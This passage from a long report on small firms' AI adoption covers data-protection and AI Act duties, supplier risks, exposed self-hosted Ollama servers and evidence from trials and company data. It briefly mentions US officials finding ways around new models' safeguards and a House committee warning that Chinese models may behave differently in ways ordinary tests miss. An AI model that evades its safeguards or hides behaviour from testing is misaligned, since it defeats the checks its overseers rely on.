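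Payroll is more awkward because the practice usually runs it on the client's instructions and is itself the processor. The AI provider then becomes a sub-processor, and the practice needs the client's written authorisation before sending it any salary data. A practice with 40 payroll clients has 40 contracts to check. That work is the same whether two people use the assistant or 20, so it adds to the fixed cost of adoption. A server in the office would avoid it. Using an open-weight model at a hosting company would not, and renting a GPU probably wouldn't either, because the data centre also holds the data.

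The GDPR also restricts sending personal data outside the EU. A firm may do so if the EU has approved the destination's protections, or if the firm uses a safeguard such as the EU's standard contractual clauses. The UK government's data survey found that 26% of British businesses that sent personal data abroad used these clauses, 16% the British equivalent and 14% binding rules within a corporate group. Firms could name more than one, so at least 44% used none of the three. Some did not need to because they sent data only to approved countries, but others probably never looked into the requirements.

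### Business terms and personal accounts

What a provider may do with data depends heavily on the type of account. OpenAI and Anthropic have for years promised not to train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept requests sent through its API for up to 30 days to check for abuse. With consumer accounts, OpenAI may train on chats unless the user opts out, and in 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats and keep them for up to five years.

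The most serious privacy problem in a small firm may be staff who use their own AI accounts. Judging by the University of Warwick's study, perhaps three of the practice's staff pay for one. Buying a business plan for all 20 would bring their use under a proper contract. Buying a server would solve the problem only if those three preferred its slower, less capable model to the one they already pay for.

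A provider cannot always delete data as promised. In May 2025, an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order, which ended that September, covered ordinary paid accounts and most API traffic but exempted the Enterprise version, which few small firms buy. During those months, a firm that had told its clients their data would be deleted after 30 days could have been wrong without knowing it.

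### Professional secrecy and foreign governments

Lawyers, doctors and, in some countries, accountants have a duty of secrecy that goes beyond data protection law. It covers a company's merger plans as well as a person's salary. The *technical guide on the use of AI tools and models by lawyers* (2026) from the CCBE, which represents Europe's bar associations, sets out a range of arrangements for law firms, starting with a device on the premises, followed by the firm's own machines in someone else's data centre, and then a model that the firm installs on rented cloud infrastructure.

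A duty of secrecy does not generally force a firm to self-host. In Germany, section 203 of the criminal code makes it an offence for tax advisers, auditors, lawyers and doctors to reveal clients' secrets. Since 2017 it has allowed them to share secrets with outside service providers where the work requires it, as long as they bind those providers to secrecy. A German practice can therefore use a cloud service whose contract binds the provider to secrecy, though a consumer subscription is very unlikely to include such a clause.

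Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or similar order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data are stored. This includes data in a Frankfurt data centre run by an American company. The law should not normally apply to a European hosting company with no American business, so a firm that worries mainly about the CLOUD Act can rent an open-weight model from such a company and avoid maintaining its own server.

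This risk matters more for a practice with clients in defence or in countries under American sanctions. The FBI has little interest in the tax returns of a small business such as a bakery.

### Duties that remain on the firm's own server

Self-hosting removes the contract with an AI provider and any transfer of data abroad, but the rest of the GDPR still applies. The practice needs a lawful reason to use the data and may use no more of it than the task requires. It must answer clients' employees who ask what it holds about them and delete data it no longer needs. If the server logs every question and answer, the practice has to search and delete those logs too.

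A firm must report a data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A cloud provider has to tell its customers about a breach of its systems, but a firm that runs its own server has to detect a break-in itself.

Under the EU's AI Act, the duties of a business that uses AI, which the Act calls a *deployer*, also depend largely on the use rather than on where the model runs. The Act bans a few practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Uses such as screening job applicants count as high-risk and require human oversight, records and notice to the people affected. A deployer must also disclose that realistic fake images, audio or video were made with AI. Drafting letters, summarising leases and reading invoices are not high-risk, so most of the practice's uses would involve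 few duties under the Act.

The EU AI Act treats a firm as the provider of a high-risk system, with far heavier obligations, if the firm puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. Installing an open-weight model to answer questions about files does not put a firm in that position.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. It also proposed that governments encourage AI literacy among staff, instead of the Act requiring every firm that uses AI to ensure it. A firm that sorts job applications with AI should check which rules are in force.

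Small firms face lower maximum fines. For most breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for an SME. A practice with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000 for such a breach.

### When a supplier changes its terms

LexBlog contends that unlimited AI plans at $20 a month were loss leaders designed to hook users, and that they are disappearing. On the assumptions in the cost table, subscriptions would cost the practice more than its own server only if the price rose from $25 to a little over $38 per person. Even then, an API or a hosted open-weight model would be cheaper than the server. A price rise by one provider is therefore a better reason to keep alternatives ready than to buy hardware.

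Providers also withdraw models. OpenAI removed several older ones from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored one of them, GPT-4o, for paying users after complaints. Anthropic's policy that year was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Someone who chats with an assistant might notice only a change of tone, but a practice that reads invoices through an API would have to test its instructions on the new model, because a different date format could cause errors in the ledger. A downloaded model does not change until its owner replaces it, which is an advantage for a fixed, repetitive job.

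Governments can end access much faster. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported on 13 June that the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released that Tuesday. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. According to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models marks a reversal* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate.

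British papers presented this as Britain losing access to advanced AI. Downing Street asked for an exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026), and *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) described Washington's answer as "zero chance". Britain did lose access to the models, but so did American customers, since Anthropic said it could comply only by blocking everyone. Anthropic's other Claude models stayed available, according to the Telegraph's *Britain cut off from advanced AI after Trump ban* (Galbraith, 2026).

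The direct damage to small firms must have been slight. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been on sale for only a few days, so firms had little time to build on them, and the practice could have carried on with an older Claude model. By November Anthropic offered a successor, Fable 5.2. The episode matters more as a precedent, because an order like this overrides any notice period in a contract. If the order had covered every Claude model, a British firm whose only API link was to Claude would have had to rebuild that link quickly.

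A second provider is a cheap precaution, and many firms already buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI. But both are American, so the same government could restrict them. An open-weight model from a European host, or one that the practice has downloaded and tested, would be a better fallback, and it need not be the model that staff use every day.

### Relying on Chinese open-weight models

Firms that self-host depend on whoever publishes the models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including Qwen3.8 27B, the strongest of the single-card models discussed above. GLM-5.2, the cheapest option in the cost table, comes from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. The list restricts exports to Zhipu but does not forbid using its models.

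In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee of the US House of Representatives published a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small rural carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. They concede that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) counts 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

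These are recommendations and are not yet binding. If Congress or federal agencies adopt them, a small engineering company that works on federal contracts would have to stop using Qwen, even on its own server. A European accountancy practice would not be affected unless it had such clients.

The committee also proposes an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Small software suppliers would have to do some of the paperwork, but the list would help customers. The committee points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from, so the practice could already be using a Chinese model through its accounting package.

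Some of the risks matter less to a small firm that has already downloaded its model. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which should not affect a practice with 20 staff. It also says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such a ban would cut off future versions and Chinese cloud services, but copies a firm had already downloaded would keep working. Self-hosting a Chinese model does not by itself send client files to China, though the developer's own cloud service would receive anything customers sent it.

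The committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently from others in ways that ordinary tests miss. A chatbot's slanted answer about Taiwan would matter little to an accountant, but an agent that writes software or can open files could do more harm. A firm should therefore limit what any model can access, whoever made it.

American alternatives exist at sizes a small firm can run. GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma3-27B both ran on a single gaming graphics card in Knoop and Holtmann's tests. The committee estimates that replacing an embedded model can take months, but its estimate is for products that companies built around a model. If the practice keeps its prompts and a few dozen test invoices on file, it could download another model and compare the results in a day or two.

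### Servers open to the internet

Ollama, one of the most popular programs for running models locally, comes with no login. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 Ollama servers in February that anyone on the internet could use, including 1,425 in France and 1,364 in Germany. A stranger could run requests on them and, in some cases, copy models the owners had customised.

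Self-hosted models usually become exposed because someone made them easier to reach. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains that Ollama by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, and that changing one setting opens it to others. A sole trader running a model on a laptop never needs to change that setting, but the accountancy practice has to change it or put other software in front of Ollama so that 20 people can reach the server from their desks. After that, only the office's firewall blocks outsiders, and one mistake in its settings can expose the server.

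An open server can expose its owner's data as well as raise the electricity bill. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that 48% of exposed machines offered "tool calling", which lets a model run functions in other programs. If the practice's server could look up client accounts, an outsider might be able to get them by asking the model in plain English, without breaking into the file server.

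Estimates of the number of exposed servers vary widely. SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,108 over 293 days, but 36% of them appeared only once, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Some machines were probably counted more than once, because home internet addresses change. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 21,100 in a single day in September 2025.

The number of exposed servers has probably grown since September 2025, but by nowhere near the 22-fold that one comparison suggests. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack reports that a search found about 25,000 servers in April 2026, against the 1,139 that Cisco had found by the same method the previous September. These counts are not comparable, because Censys found 21,100 servers that same September, so the search engine behind the smaller figure must have missed most of them.

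None of these scans identifies the servers' owners. Consumer internet providers and other fixed-line networks account for 56% of the hosts SentinelLABS saw, so many must belong to hobbyists. Scans also can't detect Ollama servers that are properly closed to outside access, so no one knows how many of those there are. The counts show that the mistake is common, but not what share of small firms would make it.

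The scans also provide rare evidence of what self-hosters run. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, well below the 27 billion of the best single-card models, and 72% of the models were stored at 4-bit precision. The leading families throughout were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which date largely from 2024 or earlier. Upgrading is free, but many owners evidently keep the model they first installed. Two of the three families are American, so self-hosters as a group depend less on China than the newest rankings would suggest.

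Software that isn't kept up to date is a danger even behind a password. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker read parts of a server's memory, including other users' conversations, with three requests. Ollama released a fix on 25 February, and the security company Cyera made the flaw public on 5 May. A firm that updated monthly already had the fix by then, but one that had not updated since installing Ollama in January was still vulnerable.

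NewMaxx also advised Windows users to switch off automatic updates, because the updater had its own security flaws, which Ollama had not yet fixed. Someone in the practice would have had to read and understand that advice, then install updates by hand. The eight hours of monthly upkeep in the cost table cover this sort of work. Firms may have less time to install updates in future, since Zhipu's newest open-weight model can, according to the House committee, build complete attacks on software by itself.

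LexBlog recommends keeping a self-hosted model on a machine with no connection to the firm's network. Outsiders can't reach such a machine over the internet, which largely avoids the exposure problem. But staff would have to carry files to it, and only one or two people could use it at a time. That may suit a solicitor with a single confidential case, but it would work poorly for 20 accountants in the week before the tax deadline.

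## Experiments: what happened when small firms were given AI or help with it

Firms that use AI may have differed from non-users from the start, so case reports and surveys can't show how they would have done without it. In a randomised trial, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random which firms get AI, then comparing the two groups afterwards. Ambitious owners are equally likely to be in either group, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the AI.

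Chance differences are a bigger problem in trials of small firms than in most trials, because small firms' earnings vary so much. In one trial in Kenya, monthly profit beforehand averaged 19,550 shillings (about $120), with a standard deviation of 23,420. With 320 firms in each group, the two averages would typically differ by about 9% even without any treatment. A single survey would reliably detect an effect only if AI changed profits by at least about 27%. Researchers can detect smaller effects by surveying firms repeatedly and adjusting for their earlier results, but a trial with 50 firms in a group is very unlikely to detect an effect on profit.

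### An AI adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 business owners in Kenya, recruited in 2023 through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. Their businesses included poultry farms, fast-food restaurants and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. A randomly chosen 322 owners got an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered each question they sent over WhatsApp with three to five suggestions. The other 318 got business guides from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. The researchers gave both groups something because owners who get help may report better results out of politeness. Only one owner later mentioned the guides.

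Four surveys over roughly the next two months measured revenue and profit. The adviser had no detectable average effect on either. Monthly profit was 25,987 shillings in the group with AI and 25,699 in the group without, a gap of about 1%.

The average combines opposite results for stronger and weaker businesses. The researchers had planned in advance to analyze separately the owners whose businesses were performing above and below the median before the trial. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, the weaker half did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while the stronger half may have done over 15% better. In the 2024 version, the estimated loss was 8%.

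The loss is more certain than the gain. If the adviser had no effect, chance would produce a loss that large in fewer than one in a hundred trials and a gain that large in about seven in a hundred.

Both halves asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and weaker owners were more likely to follow generic advice to cut prices and advertise. Price cuts can easily reduce profit. A shop that buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 has to sell twice as many after a 10% discount to make the same profit. Stronger owners chose ideas that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent. Otis and colleagues also describe a milk seller from the weaker half who had lost customers after a price rise. The seller asked the adviser how to branch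 out, tried yogurt, and failed. This explanation for the weaker half's loss is less certain than the loss, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of what the owners wrote.

The weaker owners seem to have lacked business judgement rather than practice with chatbots. The adviser's effect on the 36% of owners who already used ChatGPT at least once a week did not differ reliably from its effect on the rest. Business judgement is close to what Cohen and Levinthal meant by absorptive capacity. "You need expertise as a complement to AI access," David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School. Holtz puts the adviser's running cost at a few dollars per participant. He thinks human coaches could help provide the missing expertise.

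The adviser used a model from early 2023. A current model would probably ask better questions and offer fewer bad ideas, but the owner would still have to choose among its suggestions.

### Teaching start-ups where AI fits

The Kenyan owners got access to AI and had to work out what to do with it. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, did roughly the reverse. They gave AI to everyone and varied what the firms knew about using it. (Koning also worked on the Kenyan trial, so the two teams are not fully independent.)

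The 515 firms were high-growth start-ups from around the world. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that all of them got API credits, frontier models and technical training in a ten-week programme. A random group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

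Start-ups that saw the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They sought 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for staff did not change.

The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of start-ups, and large gains at a few firms can raise the average a lot. Suppose that 90 start-ups earn $1,000 each and ten earn $11,000 each, an average of $2,000. If the case studies lift only those ten, to $29,000 each, the average rises to $3,800, or 1.9 times as much, even though the other 90 gain nothing. The actual gains were less concentrated than this, since more of the firms found customers, but an owner should not expect 1.9 times the revenue from reading case studies.

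The result is still the best evidence that not knowing where to use AI can hold firms back even when they have the tools and technical skills. Kim, Kim and Koning call this the mapping problem. One start-up in the trial rebuilt its dispatching, bookkeeping, scheduling and debt collection as a chain of AI modules, whereas most owners would probably start with a customer chatbot and stop there.

A start-up has few established ways of working to change, though. The accountancy practice has 20 people with settled jobs and clients who expect things done in a certain way, so the same case studies might well help it less.

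### Seven trials on an online marketplace

Some small firms get AI without adopting it themselves, because a platform they sell on adds it for them. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomised trials from 2023 and 2024 at a large cross-border online retailer where most sellers are small businesses. The platform randomised shoppers in six of the trials and products in the seventh, which was on advertisements.

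| Task given to AI | What happened without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions before a sale | An automatic reply that no help was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | Sales up 2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Human descriptions, often very short or missing | Sales up 2.1% |
| Writing phone notifications | About 2,000 standard messages by staff | Sales up 1.6%, possibly by chance |
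| Rewriting titles for Google advertisements | The original titles | Sales down 4.5%, possibly by chance |
| Contesting chargebacks, in which buyers reclaim payments | Sellers, then a few outsourced workers | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating live chat | Agents in the Philippines replying in English | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

The last two figures come from the platform's own analysts, who did not report their statistical significance. One of the five researchers worked for the platform and two were its consultants.

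The 16.3% is the effect of a chatbot compared with no help, and the data are compatible with anything from about 5% to 28%. In further tests, the chatbot did about as well as human agents. Shoppers who got the chatbot with a human to fall back on spent 11.5% more than those who got only humans, though the evidence for that difference is weaker.

Product descriptions show the same pattern. Adding AI text raised sales by 6.5% where the English description had fewer than 50 words, but brought no significant gain where it was longer. AI helped most where nobody had been doing the work. This supports the idea that it helps small firms by supplying skills they lack, since an owner who cannot answer customers at night is in much the same position as the platform without its chatbot.

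It is hard to tell whether small sellers gained more than large ones. Fang and colleagues could compare the two only in the trials on searches, notifications and advertisements. Smaller and newer sellers often appeared to gain more in these trials, but most of the differences could be due to chance. The chatbot trial, which had the largest effect, covered only goods that the platform sold itself, so it provides no direct evidence about small sellers.

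The results for advertisement titles suggest that a general model may lack the knowledge a firm's trade requires. Fang and colleagues suspect that the model, which had not been adapted to advertising, left out words that shoppers search for.

### Vouchers, training grants and advice

These trials start with firms that are willing to take part, but governments have the harder job of getting help to firms that have not asked for it.

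The British government opened Help to Grow: Digital in January 2022 with a budget of £296 million. It offered small and medium-sized firms half the price, up to £5,000, of accounting or customer-management software, and later online-shop software. Most of this was not AI, but the scheme is a good test of whether a discount gets small firms to adopt technology. The target was 100,000 firms over about three and a half years, which at an even pace would have meant nearly 30,000 in the first year. The government closed the scheme after a year, and RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023) counts 1,507 applications, 1,377 vouchers and 830 firms that used theirs.

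Many owners had never heard of the scheme, and others did not find the software they wanted on its list. RSM UK Consulting also found that a sizeable proportion of the firms that used it already knew what they needed, although the government had hoped to reach firms that did not.

A software discount also leaves most of the cost of adoption unchanged. Halving the price of the accountancy practice's subscriptions would lower its adoption threshold only from nine users to eight. A voucher could change the decision for a practice with exactly eight willing users, but for few others.

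In a later survey, 75% of the voucher recipients who replied said they would not have bought the software without the voucher. That would be a large effect, but only 106 firms replied, 9% of those asked, and firms that received a discount have some reason to say it changed their decision. The early closure also ended plans to compare voucher users with similar firms.

A scheme specifically for AI did no better. The Flexible AI Upskilling Fund paid half the cost of AI training for small and medium-sized firms in professional and business services. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026), which Ipsos carried out, the government set aside £7.4 million for 2,000 firms. It approved 327 applications, and 181 firms claimed a total of £381,096, or 5% of the budget.

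Firms had to find their own courses, which some could not do, and small firms found the application burdensome for an average of about £2,100. Most of the employees who answered Ipsos's survey had already had other AI training in the past year, and about half used AI every day. Like the voucher scheme, the fund largely reached firms that had already started adopting AI.

The government planned to run the fund as a randomised trial but dropped the idea because there were too few applicants. Ipsos still has to estimate the fund's effect on productivity. Without random assignment, it will have to compare the 181 firms with others that were similar, including in how keen they were.

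One British scheme did assign firms at random. Grow with AI, in London, encouraged shops, restaurants and hotels to use chatbots, marketing automation and similar tools. Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha, in *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation of the Greater London Authority*'s programme, compared three groups. The first was invited to events where firms could meet suppliers, the second got a caseworker and a voucher, and the third got only written information. Firms in the first two groups took more steps towards adopting AI. But too few took part for a reliable estimate, and attitudes to AI worsened during the trial even though firms understood its costs and benefits better.

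One possible explanation for this apparent paradox is that some firms learned that AI at the time was not worth the trouble, since interviews showed that the tools were less ready to use than the organisers had expected. The Innovation Growth Lab's *Lessons on designing tech RCTs with SMEs* (2022) reports that the organisers aimed to recruit 500 firms over two years but had difficulty from the start in 2019, before the pandemic made recruiting harder. Today's assistants need far less setup, so the result might be different now.

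Many small firms do want help. The Small Business Charter (2026), which accredits the business schools that teach the 12-week course Help to Grow: Management, reports that over 14,000 small-firm leaders have enrolled and that the course improved firms' chances of survival. The course is not about AI, but given the results of the Kenyan trial, better management looks like sensible preparation for using it.

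Newer measures have yet to show results. The G7 blueprint advises governments on helping small firms adopt AI, but no one has yet tested whether following it raises adoption. The Mayor of London's *Mayor unveils £12m AI support package to help London's small businesses* (2026) announced practical support in June and says that fewer than one in six small and medium-sized firms use AI. That is well below the 28% that the ONS found among British micro firms that month, so the group of non-users the mayor is trying to help may have since shrunk.

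Governments also subsidise computing. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund offers up to C$300 million towards the computing costs of smaller firms. Such subsidies can matter to a company that builds AI products. But a subsidy covering half the computing bill would save the accountancy practice only about $35 of the $316 monthly cost of using the hosted open-weight model.

### Trials in progress

*AI and the Economy*, a review from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, finds that little is known about how AI will affect small and medium-sized firms. Several trials should help answer that question.

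The most relevant trial for firms like the accountancy practice is British. Aristidou (2025), in *AI Adoption*, registered a plan to invite 300 to 400 firms to half-day workshops in December 2025 and then assign them at random to three groups. About 200 firms would get nothing beyond the workshop, 50 would get a professional AI tool free for a year, and 50 would get the tool and nine months of consulting. This design separates the effect of free access from the effect of advice on using the tool. The trial runs until the end of December 2026 and will use company accounts as well as the firms' own answers.

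With groups that small, the trial will give better evidence on adoption than on revenue. If half the firms given only a workshop adopt AI, free access would have to raise that share by about 22 percentage points for the trial to detect the difference reliably.

*Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* (Pereira-Lopez, 2025) describes a registered trial of workshops in the Czech Republic on tools such as ChatGPT. Of 307 firms that expressed interest, 195 completed the first survey and 168 entered the draw. Those 168 firms volunteered and completed the paperwork, so they are probably keener and better organised than the average small firm.

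Two trials in poorer countries should add to the Kenyan evidence. Innovations for Poverty Action is working with 1,200 business owners in Tanzania on an AI adviser they can talk to, which would suit people who don't write much. Cirera's *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* drew its 600 unregistered firms from a World Bank survey list instead of waiting for volunteers, so the sample is more like ordinary firms. Its final survey is not due until 2027.

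### Advice and finished tools

The completed trials differ on who gained most. In Kenya and among the start-ups, the strongest firms did. On the marketplace, the least experienced shoppers gained most, and in earlier experiments with office workers, the least skilled also tended to gain most.

A likely reason is how much the user has to decide. A shopper who asks the chatbot about a coat only has to decide whether to buy it, because the platform has already chosen the task, connected the model and checked that it works. The Kenyan owners got a mixture of good and bad ideas about their whole business and had to work out which were which. Otis and colleagues make a similar point, noting that earlier experiments mostly gave people well-defined tasks where the AI's suggestions were all helpful or all harmful.

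If this is right, a firm with little expertise should start with finished tools for narrow tasks, where mistakes are easy to see. The accountancy practice can compare an invoice with what the AI read from it, but it has no similar way to check a suggestion to cut its fees by 10%. This is an inference from trials in very different settings, and no one has compared the two approaches in the same firms.

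### Short trials and absent rivals

All these trials were short. The start-up programme lasted ten weeks, the Kenyan surveys covered about two months, and Fang and colleagues analysed a single day of phone notifications. A firm that spends three months connecting AI to its ledger would look worse off in such a short trial, even if the connection paid for itself within the year. Short trials could also overstate the benefits, because shoppers may later lose interest in a chatbot and owners may stop asking an adviser for ideas.

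Rivals' responses are harder to deal with, because they can change the sign of the result. In the payoff table, the two accountancy practices each make 10 if neither has AI. Researchers might give AI to practice A and use B for comparison.

If firms A and B are in different towns and only A gets AI, A wins clients from its local rivals and makes 13, while B still makes 10, so the trial shows a gain of 3. If they are in the same town, A makes 13 but B drops to 6, and the trial shows a gain of 7, of which 4 is B's loss. If the government then gives AI to both because of these results, each makes 9, less than before the trial.

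The 640 Kenyan businesses were spread across the country, so few of them can have competed directly with each other, and the result is closer to the case of firms in different towns. On the marketplace, the treated buyers in each trial made up less than 3% of active shoppers. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that if the whole industry adopted AI more widely, stronger competition could offset the gains.

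Researchers could measure how AI affects the firms that don't have it by giving it to many firms in some towns and few in others, then comparing how the firms without it fared. They would need dozens of towns with several competing firms in each, far more firms than Grow with AI recruited in London.

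## Company data: whether AI use changes productivity, growth and market share

The trials of AI in small firms were short, and almost none measured what happened to firms without AI. Company records cover years and can include every firm in a market, so in principle they could show both how much AI users gain and how much other firms lose. But the firms in these records chose for themselves whether to use AI, which makes its effects hard to isolate.

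### How selection inflates the gains

Suppose the firms about to adopt AI sell $110,000 a year per employee, while the rest of their industry sells $100,000. Two years later the adopters sell $112,000 and the others still sell $100,000. A researcher who sees only the later figures will find that AI users are 12% more productive. But they were already 10% more productive before they had AI, so only about 2% could be due to AI.

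Researchers can limit the comparison to users and non-users of similar size, sector and finances, but company accounts omit important factors, such as the owner's ambition. They can also follow the same firms over time and compare their changes, which cancels out any lasting difference between the two groups. In the example, the adopters gained $2,000 and the others gained nothing, so this method attributes $2,000 to AI. If the others had also gained $1,000, perhaps because prices rose, it would attribute only $1,000 to AI. The method assumes that both groups would have grown equally without AI, so it can overstate AI's effect if the adopters were already growing faster.

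Researchers can avoid that problem by comparing firms by exposure, meaning how much of their work AI could do, rather than by whether they adopted it. They can estimate exposure from the jobs on a firm's payroll before ChatGPT existed, which a later decision to buy AI cannot have affected. An accountancy practice is highly exposed to language models, while a roofing firm is barely exposed. If exposed firms pull ahead after 2022, AI is a plausible cause, though other differences between the firms could also explain it. Higher interest rates, for example, hurt builders more than accountants.

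The measured effect of AI also depends on how long a study follows firms. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) tests these methods on artificial data in which firms lose 2% of their productivity in the year they adopt AI and later end up about 6% ahead. A study that stopped after the first year would conclude that AI lowers productivity. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* found a similar early loss and later gain, known as a J-curve, among real American manufacturers.

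### Estimates by firm size

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed European estimates. It combines company accounts with the European Investment Bank's yearly survey of about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the United States, from 2019 to 2024. Firms that used AI sold about 16% more per employee than non-users of similar size and age in the same country, sector and year. After further adjustments for assets, profitability, debt and investment, the difference was 2.8%, so these factors accounted for most of the original gap.

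To remove hidden differences as well, Aldasoro and colleagues matched each European firm with the five most similar American firms. These were in the same sector and size class and had similar records on investment, innovation, raising outside finance and formal monitoring of performance. If most of the five used AI, the researchers treated the European firm as a user, whether or not it was one. They reasoned that a European firm's own success could not have caused American firms to adopt AI. On this measure, AI raised sales per employee by 4.1% on average.

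That figure may still partly reflect selection. Well-managed, innovative European firms are matched with similar American firms, which are more likely to use AI. The final calculation adjusts for finances but not for management or innovation, so if good management raises productivity directly, some of its effect will look like an effect of AI.

The average also hides a sharp difference by size, which *AI Investment and Firm Productivity* (2025) found in Japan too, with a different method.

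| Firm size | Europe: effect on sales per employee | Europe: 95% range | Japan: effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | −5.9% | −19% to +7% | +0.8% |
| Small | −4.1% | −13% to +5% | +1.5% |
| Medium | +4.0% | −1% to +9% | +2.3% |
| Large | +7.9% | +3% to +13% | +4.2% |

The ranges are based on the standard errors that Aldasoro and colleagues report, and they are probably a little too narrow because those errors leave out the uncertainty in the matching. Only the gain for large firms is clear. The gain for medium-sized firms and the losses for the two smallest classes could be due to chance. For a 20-person accountancy practice with $2 million in fees, the range runs from about $260,000 a year less to about $100,000 more, so the European data do not show whether AI would help it. They do suggest that large firms gained more than small ones, since chance alone would produce a 12-point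 gap only about 2% of the time.

Firms with at least 50 staff made up 60% of the observations, although they are a small minority of European businesses. The 4.1% average therefore mostly reflects medium-sized and large firms.

The Japanese estimates are weaker evidence than they look. *AI Investment and Firm Productivity* predicts AI investment from outside factors, a method loosely similar to the American matches, but those factors predicted it poorly for micro and small firms, so the estimates for these two groups could be well off. The average investment it lists for micro firms is also 23.4 million yen (roughly $150,000), far more than a few chatbot subscriptions would cost.

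Both studies fit the theory that fixed costs hold small firms back, but they are less of a guide to today's assistants. The European survey counted "big data analytics" together with AI, and four of its six yearly rounds came before ChatGPT. Analytics is more useful to a large retailer with millions of sales records than to a village shop whose owner already knows most of what is in its data. An assistant can draft letters for the shop without using that data.

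The effect of AI on sales per employee was 5.9 percentage points larger for every extra 1% of total assets that a firm spent on training, and 2.4 points larger for every extra 1% spent on software and data. One per cent of assets is a lot to spend on training in a year, equal to $10,000 for a firm with assets of $1 million. Firms that train their staff that much may also be better run in other ways, so a grant for courses might not produce the same gains.

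AI users also had about 8% more employees than comparable non-users, but the difference disappeared when Aldasoro and colleagues used the American matches. The difference seems to exist because growing firms adopt AI, not because AI makes firms grow.

### Building AI and buying it

Most small firms buy AI, but the evidence of gains is strongest for firms that build it. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI in firms, only six of which compare building with buying. In one of the six, on French firms, developers were still more productive after the study adjusted for selection, but buyers were not. Castellacci places systems that firms assemble from open-source parts somewhere between building and buying, so this result is of little help in judging whether a firm would gain from running a downloaded model on its own server.

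Firms that sell AI products are a separate case. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) links each additional AI device in a company's range to about 2.9% higher labour productivity among small manufacturers and 4.2% among large ones. Only the small-firm result held up under every method tried. This shows that small companies can do well by selling AI, but not that the firms that buy it, such as a dental practice using one of these devices, benefit in the same way.

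Firms that buy the same AI tool can still use it differently. Castellacci describes how the consultancy KPMG took an assistant that its competitors can also buy and connected it to 200,000 pages of its own records of past software projects. KPMG says coding errors fell by half. An accountancy practice has a similar but much smaller archive in its past letters to clients and the tax office. Castellacci calls such new uses of bought technology "co-invention" and notes that none of the 44 studies measures it. A standard tool used in the standard way gives a firm no advantage over rivals that also have it, and firms may buy it mainly to avoid falling behind.

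### Whether users are pulling ahead

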